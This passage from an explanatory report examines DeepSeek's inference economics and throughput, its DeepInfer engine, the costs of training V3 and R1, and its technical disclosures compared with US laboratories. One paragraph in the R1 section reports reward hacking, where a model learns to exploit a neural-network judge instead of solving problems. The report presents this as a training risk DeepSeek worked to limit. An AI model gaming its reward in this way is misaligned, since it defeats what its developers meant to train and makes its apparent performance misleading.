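| Input, newly computed | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. Companies usually state profit margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 84.5%.

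DeepSeek acknowledged that its real revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, because it charged much less for V3 than for R1, offered the website and app for free, and gave discounts at night. It did not disclose how many tokens it sold at each price, so nobody outside the company can work out the real profit. About 15% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the GPU rent, but the calculation leaves out salaries, research and the cost of training. It supports the narrower conclusion that R1's list price was several times the cost of the GPUs that served it.

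DeepSeek also reported that each node processed an average of 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. The daily totals confirm that these figures are per node, not per GPU. At these speeds, 608 billion input tokens would occupy about 95.5 nodes for a day and 168 billion output tokens about 131.4. The total of 226.9 nodes is almost exactly the average DeepSeek gave. Each GPU therefore handled about 9,200 input tokens per second in prefill or 1,850 output tokens per second in decode.

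The service peaked at 278 nodes, or 2,224 GPUs, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. At night, when fewer people used the service, the company moved some nodes to research and training.

### Could others match the throughput?

By May 2025 the SGLang developers had built a similar system from DeepSeek's published components and tested it with V3 on 12 nodes with eight H100s each. For 2,000-token inputs, LMSYS reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. The output rate is well above DeepSeek's 14,800, but the conditions differed.

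The table compares four sets of results. The timing records are the profiling data DeepSeek released on 27 February, which the SGLang developers used to estimate throughput. The prefill column leaves out cached tokens.

| System | Prefill, tokens/s per node | Decode, tokens/s per node | Cached tokens per request in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, live service | 32,200 | 14,800 | 4,989 |
| DeepSeek, timing records | 62,700 | 18,600 | 4,096 |
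| SGLang, measured | 50,300 | 22,300 | 2,000 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,300 | 17,400 | 4,000 |

SGLang's fastest decode result used short requests, which need less attention computation and leave room for more requests at once. It also had a delay of roughly 100 milliseconds between tokens, so each user received about 10 tokens per second, compared with 20 to 22 for DeepSeek's users.

The partly simulated decode result, which is closer to DeepSeek's conditions, is only 6.6% below the timing records. DeepSeek speeds up decode with multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module guesses a further token and the main model checks the guess. SGLang could not yet fully combine this with its way of running attention, so the developers simulated the extra work and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right. For prefill, they simulated a perfectly even load across the experts and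 came within 5.6% of the timing records.

The developers also tested prefill and decode separately, as if the other phase had unlimited hardware. The two tests used 4 and 9 nodes, one more in total than the cluster had, so the results do not come from one complete service. The H100's faster NVLink may have helped too. The results show that outsiders could nearly match DeepSeek's software under controlled conditions, but not that they could match its live service, with changing traffic and requests of every length. DeepSeek's own prefill speed in live use was about half the speed in its timing records.

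The gain over ordinary methods is clearer. SGLang's previous setup, which split the model over groups of 16 GPUs, decoded about 4,300 tokens per second per node on the same hardware, less than a fifth of the new speed. At $2 per GPU-hour, counting only the decode nodes, a million output tokens would cost $0.20 at the new speed, about $0.30 on DeepSeek's live service and about $1 on the older setup.

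Huawei reached similar figures on different hardware. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran R1 on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips and reported 1,943 output tokens per second per chip, with about 49 milliseconds between tokens. They also assumed that 70% of the extra guesses are right. CloudMatrix384 joins 384 chips through one fast network. Splitting the requests into two groups to hide transfer time raised decode speed by only 6% to 9%, compared with up to 35% in SGLang's tests, because the faster links left less waiting to hide.

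### The serving engine

The SGLang developers had to build their own engine, the program that schedules requests and calls the kernels, because DeepSeek had not released one. In April 2025 DeepSeek explained that it had considered releasing its engine but decided against it because the code was a heavily modified copy of a version of vLLM more than a year old, the engine depended on internal tools for managing the cluster, and the company had too few people to maintain a large public project. Instead, it would contribute separate components and improvements to existing projects. It also promised to work with those projects before new models came out so that they could support each model from the first day. SGLang supported DeepSeek-V4 on its launch day a year later, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026).

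On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the engine behind its current service. It supports one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to Riley (2026) in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950 chips but not on older Nvidia generations, including the H800s that served V3 and R1.

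One of DeepInfer's main improvements is that the ordinary processor (CPU) prepares the next step while the GPU is still computing the current one, as Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* describes from the code. As kernels became faster, GPUs had been spending a larger share of their time waiting for the CPU to record the last tokens and arrange the next step. The CPU now has to prepare that step before the GPU has computed how many guessed tokens the model will accept. A request with 1,000 cached tokens might grow by one token or by several. The CPU therefore reserves enough cache for the larger number, and the GPU corrects the lengths once it has the result.

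DeepSeek announced that one cluster running DeepInfer serves 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). That is 200 times the one-day total for V3 and R1 in February 2025. Without the number of GPUs in the cluster, the figure shows the size of the service but not its efficiency.

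Revenue per GPU is more informative. DeepSeek put it at $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices, compared with a theoretical figure of about $13 in February 2025. Profit may not have risen as much, because newer GPUs cost more to rent and the model is different. DeepSeek ran all the published speed tests itself, on Nvidia chips, so they don't show how well DeepInfer performs on Huawei's.

The release is also incomplete. It includes most of the code needed to separate prefill from decode, but operators have to set up the separation themselves. The smallest setup that DeepSeek describes as efficient needs 64 GPUs for each phase. DeepSeek described how its KV cache management and load balancing work but didn't release the code for them, because it depends closely on internal systems. The missing cache code is significant for anyone who wants to match DeepSeek's costs. In February 2025 the disk cache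 supplied 56% of input tokens, so a service without one would have had to compute more than twice as many.

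## How much did DeepSeek disclose compared with US laboratories?

DeepSeek published enough about V3's training for outsiders to check its main figures against one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have usually disclosed much less about their leading models. Meta had published similar detail in 2024, and more about hardware failures.

### Do the V3 figures add up?

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from raw text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts it at 2.664 million GPU-hours, which gives the length of the run:

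2,664,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ÷ 24 hours ≈ 54 days

Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, the 14.8 trillion training tokens also take 54 days:

14,800 billion tokens ÷ 272.8 billion per day ≈ 54 days

Each token takes about 250 billion operations, so each GPU must have done:

272.8 billion × 250 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 385 TFLOPS

Zhao and colleagues report this figure. It is 39% of the H800's BF16 peak of about 989 TFLOPS, which matches the lower of their two MFU figures.

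All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that its documents are consistent but does not replace an outside audit. The checks are also less independent than they look. The V3 report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek may have calculated the total this way, from a typical speed, instead of adding up the hours the cluster was busy. If so, the total leaves out time lost to failures and restarts.

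Outsiders can verify how much computation V3's training took per token, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to about 222 billion operations for V3's 37 billion active parameters. Attention accounts for most of the remaining operations. Outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figures for the number of tokens and GPUs.

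DeepSeek used its GPUs about as efficiently in training V3 as Meta did in training Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38% to 43% for Llama, on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. V3 was cheaper mainly because it needed only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. Its pre-training took about a twelfth of the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta lists for Llama. Reaching a similar MFU was harder for DeepSeek, however, because training V3 involved traffic between experts and the H800 has slower links than the H100.

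### The $5.576 million

The best-known figure in the V3 report is a rental estimate at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote that its cost figure for V3 covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. Post-training looks especially cheap partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, whose own training cost is not included.

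Many readers nevertheless took the figure as the cost of building V3. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. CTV News compared R1's even smaller training cost with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman did not say what that sum included, so it may not be comparable with the cost of renting GPUs for one training run.

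When V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a fairer comparison on X between V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours and Llama's 30.8 million. He called V3 a frontier-grade model trained "on a joke of a budget".

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" rather than a break with the past. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model released around then should cost three to four times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. He also estimated that V3 was weaker than those models by a factor of about two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal.

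Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits Amodei's statement that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But Anthropic had not published the exact cost, so outsiders could check only DeepSeek's figure. Amodei also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls.

The essay added that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of US laboratories. It based this on reports that the company had 50,000 GPUs of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. DeepSeek has not published its total spending, and the total can't be inferred from the cost of the final training run, because the wider research programme could have cost far more.

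### What the R1 paper added

DeepSeek was unusually open about the reinforcement learning behind R1. OpenAI had shown in 2024 that models could learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, but had not published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek's method in enough detail for others to try it.

It uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks the answers to mathematics problems, and runs code against test cases. It also rewards answers that use the required format. GRPO then compares each answer with the other 15:

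advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change. GRPO uses the group's average in place of the second network that PPO, an older method, needs to predict how well the model should do.

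DeepSeek first applied this to the base model alone, producing R1-Zero. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 512 answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 through a longer process that included example conversations and a reward for keeping to one language.

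The paper also warns that when a neural network judges a model's answers, the model can learn to exploit the judge instead of solving the problem. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge reasoning problems, though it did need them for general conversation. R1's final training stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for longer led the model to exploit them.

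The version that appeared in the journal *Nature* in September 2025 filled several gaps. It gives training settings and the size of the datasets behind the judges: 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for safety. It also gives the hardware and cost, which the January version had left out. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to produce data:

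512 GPUs × (198 + 80) hours + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000, calculated at $2 per GPU hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 therefore covers an added training stage, not the training of a reasoning model from scratch.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He meant that others could now verify and improve the algorithms.

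### What stayed closed

DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so verifying the algorithm is easier than reproducing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* says that R1 is therefore not truly open source, but acknowledges that DeepSeek shared more about training than was usual. The missing data also leaves open a dispute over whether R1's success depended on copying rivals' outputs. DeepSeek said during the *Nature* review that it did not, but outsiders cannot check this.

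DeepSeek also withheld its HAI-LLM framework and full training code, so an engineer who has DeepEP, DeepGEMM and DualPipe still has to write the program that connects them, loads data, saves checkpoints and recovers from failures.

DeepSeek described some failed experiments, including one with LogFMT, a number format that stores the logarithms of values. The company hoped it would reduce the traffic returning from the experts. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version was more accurate than ordinary FP8, and a 10-bit version roughly matched BF16. But converting numbers to and from the format could add 50% to 100% overhead to the transfer, so Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek dropped it. Such results save other engineers time, but they are only a selection, and without a full list nobody can tell how much unsuccessful work lay behind V3.

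### Did the V4 reports keep it up?

DeepSeek continued to publish engineering details in 2026 but stopped giving the figures that had made V3's cost famous. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and the smaller V4-Flash. It lists their layers, learning rates, batch sizes and the 33 and 32 trillion tokens they were trained on. Its account of pre-training doesn't give GPU-hours, cluster size or cost.

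An outsider can still estimate the arithmetic. Leaving attention aside, V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3:

(49 billion × 33 trillion) ÷ (37 billion × 14.8 trillion) ≈ 3

Converting this into hours or dollars would require knowing the speed of the run and the type of chip, and even the chip is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train V4. The V4 report makes the narrower claim that DeepSeek validated its expert-parallelism method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The code DeepSeek released for that method is for Nvidia GPUs.

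DeepSeek disclosed more about training problems with V4 than it had before. It had reported no rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes for V3. V4's training was less stable. The loss jumped suddenly, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers, and the way the model chose experts seemed to make those values worse. One remedy was to use a slightly older copy of the model to choose the experts while the current copy did everything else. This slowed training by about 20%, so the system turned it on only after a spike and later returned to normal training. The other remedy was to cap the extreme values. DeepSeek said it did not fully understand why either worked.

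The report also describes how V4 drops V3's limit on how many nodes a token's experts may occupy. DeepSeek instead processes the experts in small groups, so that a GPU computes one group while the tokens for the next are arriving. It released the kernel that does this, MegaMoE, and measured general inference at 1.5 to 1.73 times the speed of versions that keep communication and computation separate.

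*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same pattern. It gives the amount of training data, 45 trillion tokens of text and images, and the learning rate at each stage, but not the GPU-hours or cost of pre-training. The report is most useful on reinforcement learning, where some answers take far longer to generate than others, leaving GPUs idle. DeepSeek first tried sending out new questions in whole batches, which caused large swings in training. It then sent a new question each time all the answers to an earlier one were finished, but a single slow answer could delay this. In the final version, the system counts finished answers regardless of which question they belong to, and sends a new question once there are enough.

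Training data remained the weakest part of DeepSeek's disclosure. The V4 paper names no specific datasets or licence sources, as The Decoder noted. DeepSeek's model card for V4 says that a small part of the data for the later training stage may be based on what users typed. The V4.1 report explains how the company filtered web pages and built practice tasks, and it gives a 7:1 ratio of text-only to multimodal tokens, but this is not enough to rebuild the dataset.

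### What US laboratories publish

US companies used to publish this kind of detail routinely. Google's 2022 *PaLM* paper, which introduced MFU as a measure, reported the model's size, the use of 6,144 chips, an MFU of 46.2% and roughly 20 spikes in the loss. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

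Competition is a more convincing reason than safety for withholding the kind of material DeepSeek released, since faster matrix multiplication code directly helps any rival. The safety argument is that cheaper training makes powerful models accessible to more people. This argument also applies to efficient training software, but less clearly to figures such as total GPU-hours.

OpenAI discloses more about the models it gives away. Its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b describes the architecture, which anyone could also read from the downloaded model, and gives the training time as 2.1 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, less than the figure for V3, for a model with about 5 billion active parameters. OpenAI did not describe its cluster or say exactly how many tokens it trained on.

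Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) omits the models' sizes and cost but explains how Google kept training going across several data centres, each with groups of 8,960 chips. When some chips failed, the run continued on the others at about 97% of its speed instead of stopping for ten minutes or more. Overall, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Google also repeated 0.25% of the steps because it suspected silent data corruption, where a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, and confirmed a hardware fault in 6% of those cases. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same problem but don't say how often it occurred.

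Meta gave the fullest account of failures. Llama 3.1 had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, V3's 54-day run would have had about 52 interruptions. DeepSeek published no count for V3, although An and colleagues had included failure records for the company's older A100 cluster. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) described networking software for clusters nearly 50 times the size of V3's, and Meta released the code.

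The table compares what each company published about one model or family.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full | Full | Full | Type only, no sizes |
| Parallelism | Detailed | Detailed | Not given | Outline |
| Training precision | FP8, with tests | BF16 | Not given | Not given |
| Network | Detailed | Detailed | Not given | Outline |
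| Failures | Types, no rates | Counts and causes | Not given | Share of time lost |
| Cost | 2.79 million GPU-hours | 30.84 million GPU-hours | 2.1 million GPU-hours | Not given |
| Training code | Main components | Communication library | None | General framework only |

DeepSeek's clearest lead in disclosure is in code. Its descriptions of parallelism and networking are about as detailed as Meta's, but DeepSeek also released the kernels and the training schedule.

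Anthropic has published little about how it trains its models, but it described its serving system in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), after users complained of worse answers from Claude. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length, and at its peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Another, in a compiler for Google's chips, could make the system drop the most likely next token. Anthropic also disclosed that it serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure," the company wrote, but it said the scale of the problem justified an exception. DeepSeek described its own serving system without being prompted by a fault.

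DeepSeek ranks lower on broader measures of openness. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, covering topics such as where data comes from, who labels it, and how a company monitors the use and effects of its models. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32, below Anthropic's 46, Google's 41 and OpenAI's 35, and about level with Meta's 31. The average was 41. Publishing a fast communication library does little to raise this score, so the index is a poor guide to how much engineers can learn from DeepSeek, though it is a better guide to how much the company tells everyone else.
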